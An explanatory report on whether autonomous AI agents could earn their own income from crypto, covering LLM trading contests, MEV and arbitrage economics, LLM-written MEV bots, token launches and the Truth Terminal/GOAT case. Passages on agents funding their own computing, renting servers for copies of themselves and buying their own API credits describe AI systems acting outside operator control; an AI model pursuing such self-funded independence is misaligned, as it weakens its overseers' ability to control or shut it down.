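A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. To profit, an agent has to be more accurate than the price. Language models might do better here than at trading bitcoin, since the questions are in words and the answers often depend on news.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American exchange, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes. They could not use leverage or put more than 15% of an account into one market. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaging 22.6%. The amount of research a model did was not correlated with its result.

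From 9 February the same models also traded on Polymarket, which settles its contracts in stablecoins, and lost only 1.1% on average. On Polymarket they could search the whole exchange for trades, whereas on Kalshi they chose from 29 fixed series of markets. That freedom may have helped, but the Polymarket trial lasted half as long, so the models had less time to lose money.

Grok 4.20, the winner of season 1.5, also took part. It lost at least 16% on Kalshi, and on Polymarket it won 71.4% of the bets it held until the event was decided. A trader with that win rate can still lose money. If each contract costs 80 cents, the trader loses 8.6 cents per contract on average. Zhang and colleagues also report a 6% gain on Polymarket for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best return in their study, but it comes from three days of trading with simulated money.

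### Thousands of agents at once

The results of contests with six or eight entrants depend a lot on chance. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe much larger groups of agents on two platforms they built. On the first, DX Terminal Pro, people put real ether into 3,505 vaults, and an agent in each vault traded 12 memecoins for 21 days. Memecoins are tokens that have no business behind them and whose prices depend on how much attention they get.

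Only 16.2% of the vaults made a profit, and the median vault ended with about 49% of its money. But users withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, so those with larger deposits probably either did much better or withdrew early.

The platform charged a deliberately harsh fee of 2.3% per swap. An agent that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would have lost half of it to fees even if prices never moved. The agents traded about $20 million in total, so they paid roughly $460,000 in fees. Because most decentralised exchanges charge far less, the result is a poor guide to what the same agents would lose elsewhere.

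The second platform avoids that problem. Several hundred agents traded perpetual futures on live Hyperliquid prices from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated accounts of $10,000. The fee changed twice, ranging from 0.045% to 0.145% a side, so Barton and colleagues recalculated the results at a constant 0.055%. At that rate the agents lost a total of $217,000 in the first seven weeks, and without fees they would still have lost $148,000. The simulation was also more favorable to the agents than the real exchange, because it left out slippage and funding payments and liquidated positions later.

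Human customers of Hyperliquid did better than the agents. Over four days, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% of the humans'. Over a week, 15% of active agents and 53% of human accounts were in profit. The humans came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, so the true gap could be smaller.

Only 3.2% of the 6,400 trades that Barton and colleagues examined ended in liquidation, but those trades caused 74% of the gross losses. The agents chose a median leverage of 5 in both calm and volatile markets, although a sensible trader would use less when prices swing more. Asking an agent to calculate how far the price could fall before liquidation didn't help. Agents that stated the figure were liquidated in 5.8% of trades, against 1.2% for those that didn't, perhaps because they mentioned it mainly when they were about to take a big risk.

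### Why backtests flatter language models

Traders usually test a strategy by running it on old prices, which they call a backtest. Backtests work badly for language models because of leakage, the same problem that affects tests on old thefts. If a recent model is asked how it would have traded in March 2020, its training data already covers the market crash and the recovery that followed. Removing dates and company names helps, but a model may still recognise an episode from the pattern of events.

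Language models also make it easy to test many strategies, which raises the chance that a useless one will look good by luck. If an agent tests 100 useless strategies and keeps those whose results would occur by luck at most 5% of the time, about five will pass. In *More of the Disease, Faster*, Longmore (2026) expects people who let a language model find and validate their strategies to lose a lot of money.

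*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) re-tested published strategies on about two decades of data and more than 100 shares. The original papers had mostly used a few shares and short periods, and the advantages they reported shrank substantially in the longer test. The strategies took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell. The poor result is hard to blame on the method, since leakage would normally make a backtest look better than it should.

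Tests on live data avoid leakage. In a 50-day trial of stocks and prediction markets, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models that did well in one market did not necessarily do well in the other, and that high scores on general language-model tests didn't predict good trading. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs on live cryptocurrency and stock markets and found that the design affected results more than the choice of model. According to Business Standard, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 live contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two.

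Luck alone would usually produce a profitable winner. If each of eight models independently has a 30% chance of making a profit, at least one will do so 94% of the time.

### How long a proof would take

Live tests have to be short if the results are to arrive while anyone still uses the model, and short tests prove very little. The usual measure of trading performance is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above interest divided by the standard deviation of returns. If S is the yearly Sharpe ratio and T the number of years, then

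t ≈ S × √T

where t is the t-statistic, a measure of how far a result stands out from chance. By convention, researchers want a t of about 2. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most fund managers would envy, needs four years to reach it. One with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16.

| Test | Length | Yearly Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 9.3 |
| *LiveTradeBench* | 50 days | 5.4 |
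| *Prediction Arena* on Kalshi | 57 days | 5.1 |
| A one-year trial | 365 days | 2.0 |

By the same arithmetic, GPT-5's heavy losses over 17 days do not prove that it trades worse than chance. Models in one contest also face the same market, so their results are not independent. The evidence against agents is that most of them lost money in several different markets and in much larger groups. Trading costs also do not depend on luck. An agent with no edge can expect to lose whatever it pays in fees, and those fees add up when it trades 1,418 times in two weeks.

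An agent has to judge its own trading on the same poor evidence. It can't tell from three good months whether it has an edge. Finding out would take four years, and computing over that time would cost $96,000 at the target rate.

### The case for agents

A trading firm is unlikely to assign an employee to an opportunity worth $2,000 a month, but an agent could live on that. An agent can also watch a market day and night and read news in any language within seconds. If small markets contain pricing mistakes that large firms ignore, an agent seems well placed to profit from correcting them.

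Constant attention to the market has helped agents less than one might expect. On the second platform that Barton and colleagues studied, the median position gained 0.23% if it stayed open for at least a day and lost 0.15% if it closed within an hour. Cryptoast's *Trading crypto* reports that only Grok made money in Agents of Wall Street, a week-long contest in July 2026 with about $1,000 per agent. Grok gained $3.69 without changing its holdings. Constant attention didn't help agents take profits either. In Barton and colleagues' data, 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point within a day, but about half of those closed at a loss. A fixed pair of orders to sell at a set gain or a set loss, which needs no language model, would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position.

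The evidence that language models can interpret financial news is stronger. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, gives models company filings, transcripts and web searches and asks them which way earnings estimates will move. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Standard. But a correct forecast earns money only if the price doesn't already reflect it, and professional firms have software that reacts to headlines long before a language model can process them. The models in *Prediction Arena* could also search the news, but they still lost money on Kalshi.

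The argument about small markets is the most plausible part. The models' smaller losses on Polymarket, where they could look for neglected questions, partly fit it. But if other people can run the same models, they replace large firms as the main rivals in such markets. On DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 agents bought the same token within one hour on 1 March. Of the 82 that had bought on launch day and still held it when Barton and colleagues checked, 89% had lost money. An opportunity is worth little when a thousand copies of an agent spot it at the same time. Small markets also have shallow pools, so an agent's own orders move the price against it.

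Better models may change this. Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, says that forecasts tend to improve with every release. But Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations to several frontier models and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of the models' decisions. Newer models have appeared since most of these trials, and only a long live test would show whether they trade better.

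Some agents may also be succeeding in secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone with a working strategy would keep quiet about it, although he also says that no trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. Secrecy makes sense, since publishing a strategy invites others to copy it. Public claims of success are often worthless. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a post, viewed 4.7 million times, that claimed a 5,860% return on Polymarket in two days. Another account later showed that the claim was impossible.

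Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the contests understate what agents could do inside a good hedge fund, with private research and better execution. That is reasonable, but an agent trying to support itself would have neither. Its position would be much closer to that of an Alpha Arena contestant, except that it would also have to pay for its own model calls.

### Whose account the agent trades from

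Many products that advertise AI trading would not give an agent an income of its own. Daodu describes Walt, a cryptocurrency app in Telegram that lets ChatGPT or Claude open and close leveraged trades for a user. Other people connect an agent to their account with a stockbroker or conventional exchange, which has usually checked their identity. They can withdraw the money or disconnect the agent. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of investment agents in decentralised finance, found that the vast majority didn't trade autonomously. One of them, TrueNorth, suggests trades that its user must approve.

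DX Terminal Pro falls between these products and an independent trader. According to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), only the agents could execute trades, but the ether in each vault belonged to a user, who could change the agent's settings. Barton and colleagues found that users who gave concrete numerical instructions were 4.2 times as likely as the median to make a profit, so some of the better results are due to human judgement as well as the model.

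In self-custodied trading, the agent holds the private key and sends its own orders to a decentralised exchange. Hyperliquid and Polymarket both accept wallet-signed orders, although their operators exclude users in some countries. Kalshi requires customers to verify their identity, so an independent agent could not have entered the longer part of *Prediction Arena*. Any profit from self-custodied trading would count as crypto-native income, but the agent would need starting capital, which a flash loan can't supply.

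## Arbitrage and MEV: profit from price gaps and transaction order

An arbitrageur buys an asset where it is cheap and sells it where it costs more, without having to predict future prices. If ether costs $2,000 in one pool and $2,100 in another, the profit depends only on finishing both trades before someone else closes the gap. This seems to suit an agent that can't forecast prices but can watch thousands of pools at once.

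On a blockchain, a trader can put both trades into one transaction that is canceled if the second trade doesn't bring in enough. This is called atomic arbitrage because either both trades succeed or neither does, so the trader can't end up holding unwanted coins. A flash loan can supply the money, so an agent with almost no savings could take part. Some price gaps are between markets that a single transaction can't reach, such as a pool on Ethereum and a company-run exchange. The trader then has to complete one trade before the other, and the price can move in between.

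Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea and described bots on Ethereum outbidding one another on fees to trade first. The paper called it "miner extractable value" because miners ordered Ethereum's transactions until validators replaced them in 2022. A person or program that looks for MEV is called a searcher.

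Searchers also earn money from liquidations. When a borrower's collateral falls too far in value, a lending service lets anyone repay part of the loan in return for collateral worth slightly more. With a 5% bonus, for example, a searcher who repays $1,000 receives $1,050 of collateral. The borrower pays the bonus, under terms that applied when the loan began.

In a sandwich attack, a searcher buys just before another user's purchase, which raises the price that user pays, then sells just after it and keeps the difference. Arbitrage brings prices back into line, but a sandwich attack does nothing for the user, so it is closer to taking money than to earning it.

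### The profit from one gap

Suppose two pools each hold 100 ether, one with 200,000 USDC and the other with 210,000. A searcher buys x ether from the cheaper pool and sells it to the dearer one. Under the constant-product rule and without fees, the profit is

210,000x ÷ (100 + x) − 200,000x ÷ (100 − x)

Each ether traded narrows the gap, and the profit peaks when the price in both pools is about $2,050, at x = 1.22. The searcher pays $2,469.51, receives $2,530.50 and makes about $61. Buying more would reduce the profit, so a larger bankroll wouldn't help.

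With a 0.3% fee in each pool, the best trade shrinks to 1.07 ether. The searcher pays $2,171.86 and receives $2,218.82, a profit of about $47. If the price gap had been smaller than about 0.6%, the fees would have exceeded any gain.

The searcher also has to pay to get its transaction into a block ahead of its rivals. If it bids 90% of the $47, it keeps $4.70, but the network also charges for computation. Two typical swaps cost about $7.40 at the illustrative gas price of 10 gwei, so the searcher would lose money. If it deducts the $7.40 first and bids 90% of the remaining $39.60, it keeps about $4. At that rate, an agent would have to win the auction for roughly 500 such trades a month to reach its target income of $2,000.

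### How the auction works

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. A searcher that finds a gap usually sends its transaction privately to one or more builders, specialised businesses that assemble blocks, and offers a payment for including it. Each builder looks for the most valuable combination of transactions that fits in a block, then bids through an intermediary called a relay to have its block used. The validator whose turn it is signs the highest bid without seeing the block's contents, and the relay publishes the block.

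Searchers compete at one stage and builders at the next. If two searchers can each make $40 from the same gap and one bids $20, the other will bid $21, and they have reason to continue until almost nothing is left. When one searcher is better than the rest, it keeps roughly

its own profit before the bid − the best rival's profit before the bid

If a searcher can make $40 and its best rival can make only $36, the searcher wins by bidding just over $36 and keeps almost $4. Assuming a 90% bid therefore means assuming that the searcher can make about 11% more than its best rival. An agent that runs the same code as everyone else can expect to keep almost nothing from a gap that everyone can see.

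An agent could try to avoid paying a builder by sending its transaction to Ethereum's public mempool, the waiting area for transactions not yet in a block. But bots watch the mempool and test whether they could profit by sending the same trade from their own address. If so, they copy it and pay more to go first. By the time the agent's transaction runs, the price gap has closed, and the agent still pays a network fee. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that agents using public mempools expose themselves to searchers in this way. Sending the trade privately hides it from the bots, but the builder can still see it, so the agent has to trust the builder.

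*When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026) adds that an agent whose decisions are predictable from public data can become a target, because a rival can work out its next trade before the agent sends it. The agent can protect itself by acting partly at random, but doing so gives up some of its profit.

### What a few large searchers earn

The largest well-measured source of MEV on Ethereum is arbitrage between decentralised exchanges and centralised ones such as Binance. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 months of this arbitrage, from August 2023 to March 2025.

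Only half of each trade appears on the blockchain, so the researchers had to infer the rest. They looked for private transactions that made the first swap in a given direction in a pool, involved coins listed on a major exchange and didn't fit any other kind of MEV. They valued the coins at Binance's prices at half-second intervals, from one second before the block to ten seconds after it. For each searcher, they found the moment when its typical trade would have earned the most and assumed it always made its second trade then. They also assumed the lowest Binance fees and ignored the effect of the second trade on the price, so they treat their results as upper bounds for the trades they identified.

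By this method, 19 searchers made $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades before paying builders. They traded $241.7 billion in all, so they made about 10 cents per $100 traded. They paid builders about 61% of that revenue, less than the 90% in the example, probably because rivals can't see all of each opportunity.

| Searcher | Revenue over 19 months | Share paid to builders | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
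| Wintermute | $71.4 million | 66% | $24.3 million |
| SCP | $71.1 million | 81% | $13.7 million |
| Kayle | $28.3 million | 57% | $12.3 million |
| Shen | $18.1 million | 35% | $11.8 million |
| Poppy | $372,000 | 46% | $201,000 |
| Ahri | $541,000 | 74% | $162,000 |
| Graves | $173,000 | 204% | −$180,000 |

Wintermute is a trading firm, and the names below SCP are labels for searchers whose identity is unknown. The top three took 73% of the revenue over the whole period and about 90% by early 2025. The number of active searchers the researchers tracked fell from 23 to 11.

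Searchers with close ties to a builder had an advantage. SCP and the builder beaverbuild belong to the same business, as do Wintermute and the builder rsync. Each searcher passed nearly 90% of its revenue from those blocks to its own builder. This isn't a true cost to the combined business, because the builder can keep part of the money or use it to outbid other builders. Kayle rose from a minor searcher to one of the top three as it sent more of its trades to Titan, whose share of blocks also grew. Wu and colleagues suspect an exclusive deal. They add that builders may secretly refund some of these payments, which might explain how Graves kept paying more than it earned.

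Independent searchers kept more of each trade, typically 30% to 70%, but made far fewer trades. Even Ahri, the least successful searcher that made a profit, averaged about $8,500 a month over the 19 months, more than four times the target income. But these estimates leave out the cost of servers and staff, and the study doesn't cover searchers who never earned enough to be noticed.

The second trade can also go wrong. According to *Second Thoughts* (2026), the trade on a centralised exchange executes almost at once, while the other trade has to wait for a block that may not include it. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026) reports that the price of ether jumped from $3,542 to $3,640 in one second on 9 December 2024. A searcher that had sold one ether on one exchange but not yet bought it back on the other would have lost $98, about as much as 29 average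 trades of that size would earn.

This kind of arbitrage requires an account at a centralised exchange. If the exchange pays in dollars, the income isn't crypto-native. Even if it pays in stablecoins, an identity check will usually stop an agent without documents from collecting them, as with many bounties. The agent could make its second trade on Hyperliquid instead, but the fee there is 0.045%, compared with the 0.01725% that Wu and colleagues assumed for Binance. The 19 searchers kept an average of only 0.037% of what they traded, so the difference in fees would take about three-quarters of the average profit.

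Atomic arbitrage needs no such account, but there is much less of it. Ladóczki and colleagues studied one of the largest pools of its type on Ethereum for 17 days in September 2025 and found about five atomic arbitrage trades and $136 in profit a day. At that rate, all searchers together would make about $4,100 a month, enough for two agents at the target income if they won every trade.

### Paying for failed attempts

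Many traders have moved to rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions separately and then post a record of them to Ethereum. On the rollups Base and Optimism, a single operator orders the transactions, a block takes about two seconds, and searchers normally can't see other people's pending transactions. Their bots therefore guess, sending a steady stream of transactions that check for a price gap when they run and trade only if they find one. Each transaction costs a small fee, even if it makes no trade.

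*There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) counted the transactions that changed nothing on the ledger except for the payment of fees. From September 2023 to July 2025, these made up 2.6% of transactions on Ethereum, 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base. Speculative searching caused 68% of those on Base. By these totals, bots on Base sent about 58 fruitless transactions for every successful arbitrage. Most speculative arbitrage bots on Optimism and Base lost money after paying for their failed transactions.

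*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher success rate of 6% to 12% for early 2025, when such bots at times used more than half of the computing capacity on Base and Optimism. The two teams count different things, but in both cases the profit from each success has to cover the cost of many failures.

Wang and colleagues also explain why low fees don't make this work profitable. Anyone can send such transactions, so new bots should keep arriving as long as the average attempt makes money. In a simplified version of their model, the number of attempts settles at

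total value of the gaps ÷ cost of one attempt

Wang and colleagues' model assumes that bots make no profit from price gaps, though they accept that operators with better equipment may keep some. Under this assumption, if the gaps on a network are worth $1,000 an hour and an attempt costs one cent, bots will make about 100,000 attempts an hour and spend everything they earn on fees. Halving the fee would double the number of attempts and leave the bots no better off. Activity on Base largely fits the model. After an upgrade cut fees in March 2024, the bots used 184 times as much capacity at their peak as before, while other users' activity grew 11-fold. When Base later raised its minimum fee, the bots' use of capacity fell by 28% in four months.

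Speed seems to matter more than paying higher fees. Gogol, Schneider and Tessone (2025) found in *When Priority Fails* that bots on five rollups rarely offered extra fees, and that on the fastest rollups failed transactions clustered at the very start of each block. But not all failures come from arbitrage. In *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, Solmaz and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the cancelled transactions on Base to bots trying to buy new tokens the moment they go on sale.

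Solana, a blockchain with low fees, has no public mempool either, and even a failed transaction costs at least 0.000005 SOL, its coin. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (Zheng, Lo and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 addresses from the leaderboards of two bot services over one month. The busiest sent 6.7 million transactions, so it owed at least 34 SOL in fees whether or not they succeeded. Of the 200 addresses, 56 behaved like MEV bots. The rate of positive profit was 62.3% among those that traded with pools run by professional firms, and about a third of that among the others. All 200 addresses came from lists of top performers, so a newcomer would probably do worse.

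### Gaps in prediction markets

Prediction markets offer a form of arbitrage that is easy to recognise. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and contracts that pay $1 on each candidate's victory cost 30, 33 and 34 cents. A trader who buys all three pays 97 cents and is certain to receive $1. But the money may be locked up for months until the result.

A smart contract on Polymarket removes the wait in one direction by letting traders exchange bets against several candidates for cash plus bets on the remaining candidates before anyone knows the result. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) traced these exchanges and estimated that traders had made $1.09 million from them since January 2024. Traders who bought complete sets and held them made only about $32,000.

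The $1.09 million is small for a whole industry, at roughly $45,000 a month. Ten addresses took about three-quarters of it, which left about $11,000 a month for everyone else, enough for five agents at the target income. The median profit per exchange fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026. At 8 cents each, an agent would need 25,000 exchanges a month to reach the target income.

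Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that Polymarket arbitrage made about $40 million in profit. For the same year of trading, Gebele and colleagues count only $291,424. The earlier team grouped trades that an address made within about half an hour, and sometimes included incomplete sets of bets. Prices can move a lot in half an hour, so some of the $40 million may have come from lucky or skilful forecasts. Gebele and colleagues counted profits only when the trader bought the bets within about ten seconds of exchanging them, or assembled a complete set within ten minutes. This probably misses some real arbitrage, but an agent that wants a riskless profit should rely more on the lower figure.

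The simplest price gap, where a bet for an event and a bet against it together cost less than $1, has almost disappeared. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, searched 3,042 basketball markets and found only seven usable gaps during games.

### Bots written by language models

A language model is too slow to decide on each trade, because it typically takes seconds to answer, while Base can provisionally confirm a transaction within 200 milliseconds. But a model can write an ordinary program to make the decisions, then study the program's failures and revise it. This would also save most of the cost of model calls, because the finished program needs none until something changes.

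*EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a system that uses GPT-5.4. One agent coordinates three others, which write the code for collecting data, planning trades and checking the results. The system tests each bot on a private copy of the blockchain and sends any error back to the agent responsible. The researchers ran the bots on more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of three networks. The system reproduced six known strategies, produced five variants, and adapted strategies to other kinds of pool and other networks. Model calls cost less than $60, and most bots planned a trade within a fraction of a second.

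Dividing the work among agents made a large difference. On a sample of 10,000 blocks, the full system's bots found 4,546 profitable trades, while bots written by a single agent with the same objectives found 109. The system still made basic mistakes. It sometimes used a search method that works only when profit has a single peak, in pools where it can have several. The researchers describe the process as free of human intervention, but experts reviewed the code for the six known strategies.

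These results don't show what such a bot would earn, because the simulation gave it unlimited money, no rivals and no builder to pay. The reported profits also depend on how the researchers priced the coins. In their main example, someone sells a large amount of ether, and two bots then buy ether at the lowered price. The researchers report a profit of 9.8 ether for the standard bot and 71.3 for the improved one. They valued the dollars the bots spent at that day's average rate, about $2,876 per ether. But the pool data in the paper imply that ether cost about $2,596 just before the large sale. If that was the true market price, the standard bot made about 0.9 ether and the improved one lost about 0.2, because it kept buying after the pool's price had returned to the market price.

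The experiment therefore shows that a language model can write working MEV bots cheaply, but gives little evidence of whether they would make a profit. Nobody appears to have published a test in which such bots competed against other searchers with real money, so an agent would have to run that test with its own. This would be fairly cheap on Ethereum, where builders usually drop a failed private trade without charging for it, but not on rollups.

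### New networks and obscure tokens

Newcomers may do better where large searchers aren't looking. Wen and colleagues describe a "vacuum period" after a new network launches, when rivals are few and profits are high. An agent that can move a strategy to another network in a few hours seems well placed to benefit, and the slowest move in their experiment took 2.4 hours.

The study by Wu and colleagues provides some evidence for this. The largest searchers mostly traded major coins and earned less than 10 cents per $100. Smaller ones that traded less common tokens earned 20 cents to $1.20 per $100, although they had to keep their trades small to avoid moving the price. But these smaller searchers also did worse as the 19 months went on, and some quit. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) attributes high profits on BNB Chain, another large network, to a few heavily traded pairs of coins rather than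 to long or complicated routes.

A new network also has little trading at first, which limits what anyone can earn there. Wang and colleagues estimate that the value of MEV opportunities grows at least in proportion to other people's trading. A network busy enough to support an agent is therefore probably busy enough to attract competitors. Wen and colleagues note that searchers adapted to the rollup zkSync within a month of its release to developers, before language models could do the work. If an agent can now move a bot to a new network for under $60, others can too, so the period before competitors arrive should get shorter.

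New networks still look like an agent's best chance of earning money from MEV. Atomic arbitrage there requires no name, account or large amount of capital, and an agent can survive on less profit than a firm would accept. But a few good weeks on one network would cover only a month or two of computing, and the agent would need to find another opportunity before the money ran out.

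## Launching tokens: income from attention

An agent that can't trade better than other people could instead create a token for them to trade. Anyone with a wallet can do this on a launch platform such as pump.fun, which runs on Solana, or Clanker, which runs on Base. Creating a token takes a few minutes, costs very little and usually doesn't require giving a name. Most of these tokens are memecoins, which depend on attention, and an agent that posts amusing things to a large audience may already have that attention.

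### Who pays the launcher

A launcher can keep part of the supply and sell it later to buyers, who lose money if the price then falls. For example, affiliates of President Trump's company own roughly 80% of the supply of his memecoin, TRUMP, according to Fortune (2026). He also earns a fee on each trade and has disclosed $636 million in income from the token.

That fee is a creator fee, a share of the trading fees that goes to whoever launched the token. Traders pay it on every purchase and sale, whether or not they profit. On some platforms it is the creator's only income at first. Clanker, for example, puts a new token's entire supply into a trading pool, which leaves the creator with nothing to sell, according to the cryptocurrency newsletter The NFA Letter.

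The currency of the fee matters because an agent can pay bills with ether but has to find a buyer for its own token first. According to Clanker (2025), its older versions charged up to 0.6%, partly in tokenised ether and partly in the new token, while version 4 charges 0.2%, all in tokenised ether. In November 2025 Clanker gave creators control of the fees it collected in their own tokens.

People also send tokens to famous wallets as gifts. The creator of a new memecoin might give an agent some of the supply in the hope that the agent will mention the coin, or that buyers will treat the gift as an endorsement. This costs the sender little, because the tokens may be almost worthless when they are sent. If the agent sells them, its income comes from the buyers.

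In an airdrop, a project gives free tokens to people who used its service early. The recipients don't have to launch a token themselves. The project's other token holders bear the cost, because the new supply tends to lower the price of their tokens.

### Paper value and realisable value

The realisable value of gifts, airdrops and retained tokens is what the agent would get by selling them. In a shallow pool, that can be far below the quoted value.

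Suppose an agent holds 50 million tokens priced at $0.001, so its holding is worth $50,000 on paper. The only pool contains another 50 million tokens and $50,000. If the agent sells everything, the pool ends up with 100 million tokens, and under the constant-product rule it must keep $25,000. The agent receives the other $25,000 before fees, and the price falls by 75%. In general, selling n tokens into a pool of T tokens and D dollars yields

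D × n ÷ (T + n)

This can never reach D, no matter how many tokens the seller has. Selling slowly doesn't help unless new buyers arrive. If the agent sold just enough each month to raise its target income of $2,000, it would still get $25,000 in total and would run out of tokens after twelve and a half months.

The agent Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave away LOBSTAR tokens worth $441,788 at the quoted price, and the recipient sold part of them for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable because the recipient kept some, but only the $40,000 could have paid for computing.

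### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI to have become rich from a token, did not launch the token itself. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built the bot on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained it on conversations with a version of Claude Opus. It posted jokes on X, many of them about goatse, an obscene image from the early internet. In the summer of 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions. That gift would cover the target income for 25 months.

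On 10 October 2024 the bot posted about a "new species of goatse". A few hours later someone used pump.fun to create a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The news site Unchained traced the launch to a wallet address but not to a person, and *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) also credits an anonymous developer. Andreessen said he had no part in the token and owned none of it.

According to Unchained, the bot gave GOAT its full endorsement after Ayrey told it that it had apparently goaded traders into making a memecoin. The Information describes the bot's promotion of the token as unprompted by Ayrey, which is therefore only partly right.

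Ayrey says that the model writes all its own posts and that he puts no messages into its prompts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. But in an interview with CIP, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says he generates several possible continuations, selects among them and steers toward the novel ones. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* adds that he approved the posts before they appeared.

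Ayrey also controlled the wallet, although he planned to transfer it to a legal entity. If the earner is whoever can move the funds, the income was his, however much of it he meant for the bot. Marino and Juels describe Truth Terminal as an agent that raised the value of its GOAT tokens to over $1 million by promoting them. The bot did promote the tokens, but this description leaves out how much Ayrey did.

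On 12 October the wallet received more than 1.9 million GOAT, which were worth about $526,000 a few days later. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GOAT's total value passed $500 million in little more than a week. It later passed $800 million, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. By then people had sent the wallet more than 300 other tokens, most of which had no real value.

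Fartcoin was one of the exceptions. The news site CoinGape, citing the blockchain analysts Arkham, reported that the wallet held more than $40 million, mostly in Fartcoin that had been worth $40,000 when the wallet received it. CoinGape is not a strong source, but its figures are consistent with each other. It reports that Fartcoin rose 62,400%, which would turn $40,000 into about $25 million.

These were all paper values. When GOAT was worth $268 million, its two busiest pools together held about $5.6 million. If half of that was in GOAT and the pools behaved like one constant-product pool, the bot could have sold its $526,000 of tokens there for about $440,000. But without new buyers, all of GOAT's holders together could have taken at most $2.8 million from those pools.

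According to a statement by Ayrey reported by ChainCatcher, he and a finance committee sold part of the Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer on 21 January 2025. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. Ayrey and the committee used some of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. A private sale avoids the price drop caused by selling into a pool, but somebody has to negotiate the terms and hold the buyer to them, which would be difficult for an agent with no legal standing.

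Attention can evidently bring in far more than $2,000 a month. It is much less clear whether an agent could have collected this money alone, since other people launched the token, held the key and arranged the sale.

### Agents that live on trading fees

An agent needs less human help to collect creator fees, because a smart contract can send them straight to its wallet. Bankr, a service that launches tokens on Base, markets this as a way for agents to fund themselves. Bankr sends 57% of a token's swap fees to the agent's wallet and can automatically use that money to pay for model calls. Bankr says the agent keeps running only as long as people trade the token.

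If the creator receives 0.5% of each trade, reaching the target income requires

$2,000 ÷ 0.005 = $400,000

of trading a month, or about $13,000 a day. If people lose interest, trading may not stay at that level for even one month. Suppose it halves every week. The total over the token's life is then twice the first week's trading. To pay for a year of computing, the agent would need $4.8 million of trading in all, including $2.4 million in the first week, and would have to save most of the fees.

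In an early case in March 2025, a user on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to suggest a name for a token and tagged Bankr, which launched DebtReliefBot based on Grok's reply. The creator fees went to a wallet that Bankr had assigned to Grok's account. This income came almost entirely from attention, but Grok didn't depend on it because xAI was already paying for Grok's computing.

The agent clawd.atg.eth came closer to supporting itself. Someone launched a token for it, CLAWD, on Base and directed the fees to the agent's wallet, according to DeFi Prime's *The AI Agent Economy Onchain*. The agent then deployed a smart contract to lock up the proceeds. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges* reports that CLAWD was worth around $30 million at its quoted price in late January 2026.

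That valuation doesn't show how much the agent received, because fees depend on trading volume. But a token of that size needs little trading to support an agent. If only a thousandth of its value were traded each day, a 0.5% fee would bring in about $4,500 a month. Austin Griffith, an Ethereum developer with a following, set up the agent, which probably helped it get noticed.

DeFi Prime also reports that agents have rented servers for copies of themselves with bitcoin and bought their own API credits. These second-hand accounts don't establish how much people helped. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a wallet gives an agent automation rather than autonomy. The agent can pay without anyone's approval, but its operator can still turn off the server.

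### How most launches end

Few tokens keep a market for long. Solidus Labs, which sells software for monitoring cryptocurrency trading, examined about 7 million tokens launched on pump.fun between January 2024 and March 2025. Only about 97,000 of them, or 1.4%, kept at least $1,000 of liquidity, meaning money and tokens available for trading.

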